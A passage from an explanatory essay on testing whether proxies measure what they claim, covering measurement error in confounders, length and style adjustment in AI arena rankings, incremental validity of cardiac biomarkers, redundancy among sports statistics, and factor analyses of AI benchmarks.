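| 30 | .60 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | .50 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | .40 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .30 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | .20 | 76% | 25% |

The largest studies do worst even though their confounders are the weakest, because a large sample makes even a tiny leftover association detectable. A reliability of .80, which psychologists normally consider acceptable, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

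Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each score as a true value plus error and estimate how the true values are related. If a study measures the confounder several times or with several questions, the researcher can estimate the error from how well the answers agree. With only one measurement, the researcher has to assume how reliable it is, so Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities.

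For a single confounder, a researcher can do this by hand. If a is the assumed reliability, the top of the fraction becomes a·r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz), and each 1 under the square root becomes a. For the teacher's guesses, the results are:

| Assumed reliability of the guesses | Partial correlation of shoe size and reading |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | .31 |
| .90 | .25 |
| .80 | .16 |
| .70 | .00 |
| .60 | −.34 |

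If the researcher knows only that the reliability is between .60 and .90, even the sign of the corrected estimate is uncertain. The correction also assumes that the errors are random, which would be false if a teacher tended to overestimate the ages of good readers.

Westfall and Yarkoni tested whether a personality scale for honesty and humility predicted self-reported illegal drug use beyond an older set of five traits. It did only if they assumed a reliability of at least .78. The reliabilities they could estimate from the data averaged .74, so the evidence was weak at best.

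A correct analysis needs more data when the confounder is measured with error. In their simulations, when the confounder was closely related to both the predictor and the outcome, an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of .30 required about 80 cases if the confounder was measured perfectly, 180 if its reliability was .80 and 1,200 if its reliability was .40. An evaluator with a dozen independent AI models can therefore do little to adjust for a noisy confounder.

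Measuring the confounder better may be more practical. Many benchmarks require answers in a computer-readable format such as JSON, and a model that handles the format badly will appear to lack the ability the benchmark targets. Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend comparing the score with a baseline that tests only the confounding skill, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. For example, an evaluator could ask the model to put answers it already has into JSON. This test is easy to run, so the evaluator could repeat it until the measurement error was small.

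### Confounders nobody has measured

Researchers can't adjust for a variable they haven't recorded, but they can work out how strong it would need to be to explain the correlation between a proxy and an outcome. For one confounder to explain it completely, the product of the confounder's correlations with the proxy and with the outcome must equal that correlation. Since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least .60 to explain a correlation of .60. If every plausible candidate falls below .60 with at least one of the two measures, none can explain the whole correlation alone, though several together might.

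For AI models, the information needed to adjust for confounding is often a trade secret. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that developers often withhold their training data mix, even when they release the model. Observational data alone can't show that no confounding remains, so researchers also need experiments or prior knowledge of how the data arose.

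König and colleagues describe a partial solution to this problem. Some models were trained on much more material resembling the test than others, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models extra training on material relevant to the test before comparing them. This should make their training more alike, but the comparison then measures how well each model adapts to the test, which may differ from the ability its original training gave it.

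### Teammates and opponents in basketball

Basketball analysts know the main confounders exactly but still have trouble adjusting for them. A player's plus-minus is the points the team scores minus the points it concedes while that player is on court. It is a proxy for how much the player helps the team win, but four teammates and five opponents also affect it. If each of the four teammates improves the margin by 2 points per 100 possessions, a player who contributes nothing will average +8 against average opponents.

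Adjusted plus-minus uses regression to separate the players. Analysts divide games into stints, periods in which the same ten players stay on court, and fit the equation

home margin = home advantage + sum of home players' ratings − sum of away players' ratings + error

with the margin measured per 100 possessions and longer stints given more weight. A player's rating estimates how much the margin would change if that player replaced an average one and the other nine stayed the same. Analysts can estimate it because coaches keep changing the line-up, so most players appear with and without each of their teammates.

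If two players always appear together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Suppose their team averages +6 with both on court and everyone else is average. Ratings of 6 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 3 and 3, or 10 and −4. Players who are almost always together are nearly as hard to separate. Suppose the two share 96 of 100 equally long stints and average +6 in them, and the first player appears without the second in the other four and averages +10. Ordinary regression rates the first player at +10 and the second at −4. This 14-point gap depends entirely on the four stints apart, which may just have been lucky.

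Ridge regression makes such extreme ratings less likely. Ordinary regression finds the ratings that minimise the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty to that sum, λ times the sum of the squared ratings, so a larger rating is favoured only if it reduces the squared errors by more than it increases the penalty. With λ = 50 in this example, the ratings become about 2.7 and 2.1. They are much less sensitive to luck in four stints, but they add up to only 4.9, less than the +6 the pair actually averaged together.

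The penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing any games, that players' ratings follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A larger λ means a narrower distribution. This assumption is reasonable for most players, but the penalty divides credit almost equally between two players who usually appear together. If one is a star and the other contributes little, the weaker player gets too much.

Analysts usually choose λ by checking which value best predicts games they left out of the calculation. That check won't reveal a wrong division of credit if the two players always play together in those games too, because only their combined rating affects the prediction. A club would discover the mistake after it traded one of them.

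### Length and style in rankings of AI models

Public rankings of AI models often use almost the same regression. On websites called arenas, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a rating and sets the log odds that A beats B equal to A's rating minus B's. If researchers use these ratings as a proxy for capability, one worry is that voters may reward presentation, such as longer answers or more headings and bold text.

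The preference for longer answers varies with the judge and the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judges, favoured longer answers considerably more than human judges did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. In *SocialArena* (2026), where people compared short role-playing answers, the longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements to the Bradley–Terry regression. It divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Of these features, length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most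 of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The other method, length-controlled AlpacaEval, fits a regression to the verdicts of a model judge. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the regression as having separate terms for the models' abilities, the difference in response length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off, so each additional word counts for less.

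Adjustment is now routine, though arenas don't apply it everywhere. In 2025, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, extended its style features with *sentiment control*, which added the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 it stopped adjusting its search ranking by default, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes from conversations that turn into a comparison partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier. Position is much easier to adjust for than length, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

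Tests with model judges use similar corrections. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the length adjustment built into the Arena-Hard-v2 test lowered the score of the paper's own training method from 20.40 to 17.30 on hard prompts. The method still outscored two competing methods, which got 16.93 and 14.07.

The main objection to adjusting for length is that quality may affect votes through length. A complete answer is often longer, and voters may prefer it because it is complete. Adjusting for length then removes some of the quality that the ranking is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, noting that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) gives a similar warning about positive sentiment.

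*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that adjusts for style by default. In July 2026, turning on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on the live ranking and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In the paper's own analysis, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

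The regression couldn't cleanly separate the effects of the style features, because long answers also tend to have more bold text and more lists. When bold text was the only style feature included, having one standard deviation more of it than the rival answer was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the regression also included the other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when it included length and language as well.

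Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether adjustment made the ranking agree more closely with benchmarks that don't use votes, as it should if style only biased the votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of .717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This fell to .703 after adjustment for formatting and .635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks tested, but every confidence interval for the change included zero. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had moved furthest on the live ranking. So there is no good evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better, and not enough to conclude that it is worse. They recommend publishing both rankings.

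Corrections can also go too far. Developers often train models on human preferences, which tends to make their answers longer. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested an existing correction that removed 77% to 89% of the added length. The resulting models preferred the shorter answer in pairs where length was at issue, so the correction reversed the bias.

Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on an adjustment by comparing the estimates with and without it. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much model judges favour their own answers, then added a separate length term for each judge. The estimates barely changed, so length probably doesn't explain the favouritism. Researchers can also restrict the comparison instead of adjusting for the confounder. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured biases other than length, it used only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice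 as long as the chosen one. This requires no assumption about how a judge's preference varies with length, but a twofold difference is still large enough to influence a judge.

Neither check can separate length from completeness. Doing so requires answers that differ in one but not the other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) built such pairs for model judges by padding some answers and cutting others short. A judge that favors length regardless of quality should prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while a judge that responds to quality should prefer the uncut answer but not the padded one. The study also compared formatted answers with plain prose, at first always showing the formatted answer first. A preference for formatting would then have looked the same as a preference for the first answer, so the researchers reran those 50 pairs with the order reversed and averaged the results.

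## Testing whether a proxy adds to the measures already in use

Even if no confounder explains a proxy's correlation with the outcome, the proxy may only repeat information from existing measures. A test of incremental validity estimates how much the proxy improves on predictions made from those measures alone. The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from the existing measures and another that also includes the proxy, then compares how accurately they predict the outcome for cases left out of both fits.

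The held-out cases are necessary because adding a variable to a regression, even a column of random numbers, almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it. With n cases and p existing measures, a useless variable will on average account for 1/(n − p − 1) of the remaining variance. Suppose an evaluator has 12 AI models and one benchmark that accounts for 60% of the variance in the outcome. Adding a useless second benchmark would appear to explain about 4 percentage points more, and adding ten useless benchmarks would fit the 12 models perfectly.

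With so few cases, the analyst can cross-validate by leaving out one group of cases, fitting both models to the rest, predicting the left-out group, and repeating this for every group. All settings of one base model should go in the same group. Otherwise, the analyst will test predictions on near-copies of the cases used to fit the models.

### Measuring the improvement

For a numerical outcome, the usual measure of improvement is the gain in R², the share of variance the model accounts for. On held-out cases, R² is 1 minus the model's squared errors divided by the squared errors from guessing the average. Adding a useless proxy tends to lower held-out R² slightly.

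With one existing measure z, the gain from adding a proxy x in a very large sample is

gain in R² = (r(xy) − r(xz)r(yz))² / (1 − r(xz)²)

Suppose the existing measure correlates .60 with the outcome, so it accounts for 36% of the variance. A new proxy correlates .50 with the outcome, so it accounts for 25% by itself, but it also correlates .70 with the existing measure. Adding the proxy to the existing measure raises the proportion of variance explained by (.50 − .70 × .60)²/(1 − .49) ≈ .013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

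For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a heart attack, researchers often report the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case than to a random non-case. Suppose a model gives risks of 30% and 10% to two people who go on to have heart attacks, and risks of 20%, 5% and 5% to three who don't. The case has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a case and a non-case, so the c-statistic is 5/6, or .83. Random guessing would give .50.

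The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions. If the model doubled everyone's predicted risk, the c-statistic would still be .83, but a doctor who prescribed a drug to anyone above a certain predicted risk would treat too many people. The analyst also needs to check calibration, how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

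A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. *BIMS-GA*, which developed a panel of markers for pancreatic cancer, compared five kinds of classifier whose c-statistics differed by less than .05, but two gave untrustworthy probabilities. Calibration can also fail when the disease becomes more or less common. In the study, where just over half the samples were tumours, a positive result meant a 90% chance of cancer. If only 5% of the people tested had cancer, the same result would mean a 29% chance.

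### Why a large odds ratio isn't enough

Many studies report instead that a marker has a significant coefficient or a large odds ratio after adjustment for existing measures. A significant coefficient is evidence only that the association isn't exactly zero, and in a large sample even a tiny association can be significant. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association, but a marker with a large odds ratio can still be poor at distinguishing people who have the outcome from those who don't.

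Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, explain this with a marker that is either positive or negative. If T is the share of cases with a positive result and F is the share of non-cases with one, then

odds ratio = [T/(1 − T)] × [(1 − F)/F]

A marker can have an odds ratio that epidemiologists would usually consider large and still miss most cases. If a marker with an odds ratio of 3 is positive in 10% of healthy people, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease are 3 × .10/.90, or 1/3, so the marker detects only 25% of cases. Detecting 80% of cases with the same rate of false positives would require an odds ratio of 36.

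The table shows how many healthy people a marker wrongly flags when it detects 80% of cases. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the figures for odds ratios of 1.5, 10 and 50, and the row for 3 follows from the formula.

| Odds ratio | Healthy people wrongly flagged | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | .54 |
| 3 | 57% | .61 |
| 10 | 29% | .76 |
| 50 | 7% | .86 |

Pepe and colleagues also give an example of adding a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, CA-125, to an existing one, CA-19-9. After adjustment for CA-19-9, CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 and a p value of .002, so many researchers would report it as an independent predictor. But at a false positive rate of 5%, adding CA-125 raised the share of cancers detected from 68% to 71%.

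Cook, in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, criticises the c-statistic because a marker with an odds ratio of 3 may hardly affect it and yet matter to a patient. For example, if someone's risk would be 10% without the marker, an odds ratio of 3 raises it to 25%, which might well justify treatment. This is compatible with what Pepe and colleagues found, because a marker can matter a great deal to the few people who have it while barely changing how well a model ranks everyone else. Pepe and colleagues accept that such a marker can help to choose groups for prevention programmes or clinical trials. If a decision depends on a threshold, the most useful figures are probably how many people the proxy moves across it and how many of those moves are right.

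### Ten markers for heart disease

In 2006, cardiologists had many markers in blood and urine that predicted heart disease, but little evidence on whether adding them to ordinary risk factors improved prediction. In *Multiple Biomarkers for the Prediction of First Major Cardiovascular Events and Death*, Wang, Gona and colleagues (2006) tested ten markers, nine from blood and one from urine, in 3,209 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study in Massachusetts. They chose markers that earlier research had linked to death or heart disease, including C-reactive protein, which indicates inflammation, and B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Over a median of 7.4 years, 207 people died and 169 had a first major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke.

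Wang and colleagues combined the best predictors into one score for death and another for cardiovascular events. After adjustment for the conventional risk factors, people in the top fifth of the first score had 4.08 times the death rate of people in the bottom two-fifths. For cardiovascular events, the ratio was 1.84. The c-statistics were less impressive:

| Predictors | Death | Major cardiovascular event |
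|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | .75 | .68 |
| Age, sex and marker score | .79 | .70 |
| Age, sex and conventional risk factors | .80 | .76 |
| All of these | .82 | .77 |

The fourfold ratio compares people at the two ends of the scale, whereas the c-statistic also counts the many pairs of people in between, most of which the conventional factors already rank correctly. The markers raise the c-statistic for death by .04 when the model has only age and sex. About half of that gain disappears once blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and the other conventional factors are in the model, so testing the markers against age and sex alone would have made them look about twice as useful. Even the remaining gains may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues selected the markers, set their weights and calculated the c-statistics on the same people.

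A much larger study, *Prognostic Value of Cardiovascular Biomarkers in the Population* (Neumann, Twerenbold and colleagues, 2024), supports their conclusion. It pooled 28 cohorts with 164,054 people, of whom 17,211 developed cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries. All five markers tested were significantly associated with the disease after adjustment. But among people under 65, adding three of them to the established risk factors raised the c-statistic for ten-year risk only from .812 to .819. Neumann and colleagues predicted each cohort's results from the other cohorts, so overfitting is unlikely to have inflated this gain.

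The markers were more useful for predicting heart failure and death, and in people over 65. Other studies also find larger gains when the outcome is closer to what the marker measures. In a trial cited in *NT-proBNP improves prediction of cardiorenal complications in type 2 diabetes*, researchers measured a by-product of B-type natriuretic peptide in 14,565 people with type 2 diabetes. Adding it to the model raised the c-statistic for cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure from .76 to .82. A marker that adds almost nothing to the prediction of one outcome can therefore still be valuable for predicting another.

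The gain also depends on how good the existing model is. *Natriuretic peptides testing and survival prediction models for chronic heart failure*, a systematic review, includes several studies that added these peptides to the Seattle Heart Failure Model, which predicts survival. The peptide raised the model's c-statistic by .02 from a baseline of .81 in Ky's 2011 study, and by .07 from a baseline of .71 in May's 2007 study.

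### Poorly measured comparators

A proxy can also appear to add information because the existing measure is noisy. In the school where a teacher guesses children's ages with a reliability of .70, the guesses account for 39% of the variance in reading scores. Adding shoe size raises this to 45%, although shoe size is unrelated to reading among children of the same age.

Held-out data won't reveal the problem, because shoe size really does improve predictions from the guessed ages. It is a second noisy indicator of age. A school that only wanted to predict reading scores, and couldn't find out the children's birthdays, would be right to use shoe size. But it would be wrong to conclude that shoe size reflects something about reading that age doesn't. With the actual birth dates, age alone would account for 56% of the variance and shoe size would add nothing.

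The best check is to improve the measure already in use and see whether the proxy then adds less. If four teachers guessed independently and the school averaged their guesses, the reliability would rise to about .90. The average would account for 51% of the variance, and shoe size would add less than 1 percentage point instead of 6.

Westfall and Yarkoni suspect that many published claims of incremental validity are spurious for this reason. The heart studies could have this problem too. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so a marker that reflects years of high blood pressure might improve on predictions from a single reading, even if it measures nothing besides blood pressure.

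### Agreement among redundant measures

People often take agreement among several measures as confirmation, but redundant measures will agree even when they are all wrong. The variance of an average shows how little each extra one contributes. Suppose k measures each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ on average. The variance of their sum has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², so the variance of their mean is

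σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

The mean of m independent measures would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of measures:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve measures with an average correlation (ρ) of .79 count as about 1.2 independent measures, which is 12 divided by 1 + 11 × .79, or 9.69. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.27 here. With an average correlation of .30, twelve measures would count as 2.8.

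The formula doesn't show why the measures correlate. They may all reflect the target accurately, in which case any one of them would have done nearly as well as the average, or they may share a confounder, which averaging doesn't remove. If the .79 is a correlation between the measures' errors, averaging all twelve reduces the typical error by only about 10%, compared with 71% if the errors were independent. So if twelve such benchmarks all rank one AI model above another, that is only slightly better evidence than one benchmark's ranking.

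### Basketball and hockey statistics

Sports analysts have so many statistics that redundancy is a practical problem. In *Meta-Analytics*, Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016) proposed three criteria for judging a statistic, each scored from 0 to 1. They applied the criteria to 70 statistics from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 40 from the National Hockey League (NHL), using seasons from 2000 onwards.

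| Criterion | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How far differences between players within a season exceed chance | 1 − (variance due to chance ÷ variance between players) |
| Stability | How consistent a player's results are from season to season, apart from chance | 1 − (variance within players across seasons ÷ total variance), after subtracting chance variance from both |
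| Independence | How much of the statistic the other statistics can't predict | 1 − R² from predicting it with the others |

Discrimination is the reliability of one season's statistics. To estimate the variance due to chance, Franks and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of games from each team's season and recalculated every player's statistics.

Three-point percentage did worst on both discrimination and stability. More than half of its variation between players in a season was luck. Free-throw percentage also separated players poorly within a season, but it was very stable over the years, probably because free throws depend little on teammates or tactics. Rebounds, blocks and assists scored highly on both criteria, largely because they vary by position. A club choosing among centres, who all get many rebounds and blocks, would find those statistics less useful.

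The most redundant basketball statistics were those meant to summarise a player's overall value. Franks and colleagues examined win shares, value over replacement player, player efficiency rating, box plus-minus and points, and found that a single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in all five. If the five correlate equally with one another, their effective number is about 1/.75, or 1.3, so leading the league in all of them is closer to one independent piece of evidence than to five. Defensive statistics overlapped less, with a single dimension accounting for 51% of the variation in five of them. Steals were among the least redundant statistics, with an independence of .40 given the other 69.

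In hockey, the most clearly redundant statistics were the percentages of play that a player starts in the defensive and offensive zones. Each almost perfectly predicts the other, since starting more often in one zone means starting less often in the other. Takeaways, which count how often a player wins the puck from an opponent, had an independence of .73. Franks and colleagues connect this figure to hockey's shortage of defensive statistics.

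A high independence score can also reflect noise, because other statistics can't predict random error. If half the variance in a statistic is luck and no other statistic shares that luck, its independence will be at least .50 even if it measures no separate skill. Analysts therefore need to check discrimination before they treat an independent statistic as new information.

None of the three criteria involves winning games. Franks and colleagues point out that the postcode of a player's birthplace would score perfectly on all three and be useless for choosing a team. They suggest adding relevance as a fourth criterion, which could be a statistic's relationship with wins or revenue. Incremental validity tests relevance directly, so a statistic that others predict almost completely might still pass if the small remainder is related to winning.

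### When a redundant proxy is worth having

A proxy that adds nothing to an existing measure may still be a good replacement for it. To test this, the analyst compares a model containing only the new proxy with one containing only the old measure. In Wang and colleagues' data, the marker score predicted death almost as well as the conventional risk factors (c-statistic of .79 against .80), but it was a poor replacement for them in predicting cardiovascular events (.70 against .76).

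Whether a proxy is worth adding often depends on its cost. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors might accept a small improvement in prediction from a simple, inexpensive test but require a large one from an expensive test. A redundant proxy can also be useful if its results are available sooner. If a one-hour test ranks AI models in nearly the same order as a month of trials with customers, a developer can use it to choose which models to put through the trials.

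Some redundant proxies are useful because they are harder to manipulate. A study of volunteers with no reason to lie would probably find that a blood test for smoking adds little to a questionnaire. A life insurer would learn more from the same test, because smokers pay higher premiums and some applicants who smoke will deny it.

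## Testing whether AI benchmarks measure separate abilities

AI developers publish separate scores for reasoning, knowledge, coding and many other abilities, but models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. A new benchmark may therefore measure what existing ones already measure. To test its incremental validity, as cardiologists did with markers for heart disease, a developer needs an outcome to predict, and many developers don't have one. Researchers instead study the correlations among benchmarks, often with factor analysis.

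### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor. A factor is an unmeasured variable that influences several test scores. With a single factor, the model for each test is

score = loading × factor + remainder

The analyst rescales the scores and the factor to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other. A test's loading is then its correlation with the factor. Any two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 would have pairwise correlations of .72, .63 and .56.

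In practice, the analyst knows the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. In this example, .72 × .63/.56 = .81, which is the square of the first test's loading and the share of that test's variance that comes from the factor. The other 19% is specific to the test and includes measurement error. The variance that comes from the factors, added up over all the tests, is called the common variance.

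One factor often can't explain all the correlations between tests. Suppose a researcher gives AI models three maths tests and three language tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at .70 and tests of different kinds at .40. Two factors reproduce these correlations exactly. All six tests load √.55, or about .74, on the first factor. On the second, the maths tests load √.15, or about .39, and the language tests load −.39. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at .55 + .15 = .70, and a maths test and a language test at .55 − .15 = .40. The first factor accounts for .55/.70, or 79%, of the common variance.

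The same correlations fit equally well if the models have a maths ability and a language ability that correlate at .40/.70, or .57, so they don't establish that the models have one main ability. Analysts call switching between these two descriptions a rotation, and the correlations can't show which is right. With two equally large groups of tests like these, the first factor's share of the common variance is (1 + φ)/2, where φ is the correlation between the two abilities. Even two unrelated abilities would therefore give a first factor with a 50% share.

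The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a common method, uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the scores can have if the squared weights add up to 1. Each later one is the largest variance of such a sum that is uncorrelated with those before it. The six tests in the example give eigenvalues of 3.6, 1.2 and four of .3. The analyst generates random data with the same number of models and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data. With thousands of models, random data would almost never give a second eigenvalue as large as 1.2, so the analyst would keep both factors. With 30 models, random data often would, so the analyst would keep only one factor, although the correlations are the same.

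### A general factor that follows model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the accuracy of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The models came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The questions covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm, reading a table about penguins and tracking objects as people swap them. Rank correlations between groups averaged .64 and ranged from .11 to .93.

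Kearns kept five factors. The first accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 groups. Models' scores on this factor also correlated with their size, measured by the logarithm of the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An S-shaped curve based on size accounted for 47% of the variation in these scores.

To remove the effect of size, he fitted a similar curve to each group of questions and correlated the prediction errors. This is a partial correlation that uses a curve instead of a straight line. The average correlation fell from .64 to .48, so among models of the same size, those that do better on one group of questions still tend to do better on the others.

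Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 2024 and interpreted it as a general ability. Kearns argues that it is a proxy for size, but his results support a weaker conclusion, since size accounts for less than half of the variation in the factor and most of the correlation remains after adjustment. He also held out each of the 19 groups of questions in turn and predicted how the top fifth of models would score on it. Predictions from size alone had larger errors than predictions from his factors for every group. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Adjusting for it may remove too little of the effect of scale, just as adjusting for a teacher's guesses of children's ages removed too little of the effect of age. The correlation at equal scale could therefore be lower than .48.

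In another analysis, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped relationships and let size influence the factors. The first factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. The transformation without any term for size also gave 41%, so the fall came from the transformation rather than from removing size. The first factor's share therefore depends heavily on the scale the analyst uses for the scores.

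The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. The leaderboard's models shared only 64 architectures, and many were probably closely related. Parallel analysis treats every model as independent, so it may have kept too many factors.

### Release date and economic benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates in place of model sizes, which the companies behind the leading models mostly don't publish. Its data come from a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models with the same harness (the software that prompts a model and scores its answers). On 6 July 2026, the ranking had usable scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning or effort setting). The main analyses use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

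Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. GDPval tests professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests jobs on a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test conversations in which the model uses software to help a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. All 12 benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at .79 on average, so together they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent measures.

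Parallel analysis kept one factor. A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, above the 50% that Zhu had decided in advance would count as dominant. That threshold is low, because two equally large groups of tests would pass it if the abilities behind them had any positive correlation. The first eigenvalue is better evidence of dominance. It was 9.53 out of a total of 12, so one weighted sum of the scores captured 79.4% of all the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first of the three factors (R² = .505).

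Zhu then used a straight line to predict each benchmark's scores from release date and repeated the factor analysis on the prediction errors. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

The starting figure is uncertain too:

| Version of the analysis | First factor's share before date adjustment |
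|---|---|
| Main analysis | 74.5% |
| One configuration per base model (89 models) | 90.2% |
| Scores near 0% or 100% stretched out (logit transformation) | 91.8% |
| Ranks instead of scores | 94.5% |

With one configuration per base model, the drop after date adjustment was 24.1 points. Zhu's plan had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial drop, so this analysis passed, while the main analysis fell a tenth of a point short. That shortfall hardly matters because the main estimate's interval is so wide. Zhu also acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of the fall from 72% to 41% in Kearns.

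### Two tests with different answers

Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others don't. The first test was whether they form a separate factor after adjustment for release date. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so under the rule in the plan, the economic benchmarks don't form their own.

This rule makes it hard to find a second factor when the first is so dominant. In the unadjusted scores, the eleven eigenvalues after the first summed to only 2.47. The second had to exceed 1.57, almost two-thirds of that sum, to be kept, but it was .91. With 96 configurations, the rule could easily have missed a modest but real economic ability.

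When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one, from .50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. (Loadings can exceed 1 when the factors correlate.) But that factor wasn't specific to economic benchmarks. A test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers had a loading of .69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, and a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, had a loading of .82.

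In the second test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark and summarised the remaining eleven by their mean and, separately, by scores on three factors. Zhu then used each summary to predict the removed benchmark for configurations left out of the fit. Zhu re-estimated the factors without each group of left-out configurations, so that their scores couldn't influence the factors used to predict them.

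With ridge regression, the mean accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the economic benchmarks and the three factors for 80.8%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5). The first factor alone accounted for only 11%, so using it as the baseline instead of the mean would have made the three factors' advantage look much larger.

The result also depended on the prediction method. Elastic net, another form of linear regression, gave a gain of .036. With two methods that combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean, by .23 and .18. The linear results are more credible because the tree methods made larger errors than ridge regression when they used the mean, and with three inputs and so few configurations they had more chances to fit noise. But the plan didn't specify a method, and Zhu reports ridge regression as the main result because it had the lowest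 error.

Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks are special. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more, by .048 on average. Also, when Zhu removed GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors.

A benchmark that others predict well overlaps with them. Any new information from an economic benchmark must be in the 19.2% of variance that the factors couldn't predict, which also includes measurement error. The predictive test shows that one index is too simple a summary of the 12 benchmarks. Zhu points out that showing that economic benchmarks add information would require removing all four at once or comparing them with an outcome outside the ranking.

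### A protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu recommends that developers run a structural test and a predictive test on any new benchmark, using scores and release dates that rankings already publish. For the structural test, the developer adjusts the scores on every benchmark for release date, fits several correlated factors to what remains, and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. For the predictive test, the developer checks whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict the new one better than their mean does, with an interval for the improvement that excludes zero. Zhu also recommends reporting results for both linear and tree-based methods.

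| Structural test | Predictive test | Zhu's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The benchmark adds an ability |
| Fail | Pass | It has something in common with the others beyond the general index, but no factor of its own |
| Fail | Fail | It measures the general trend of progress again |

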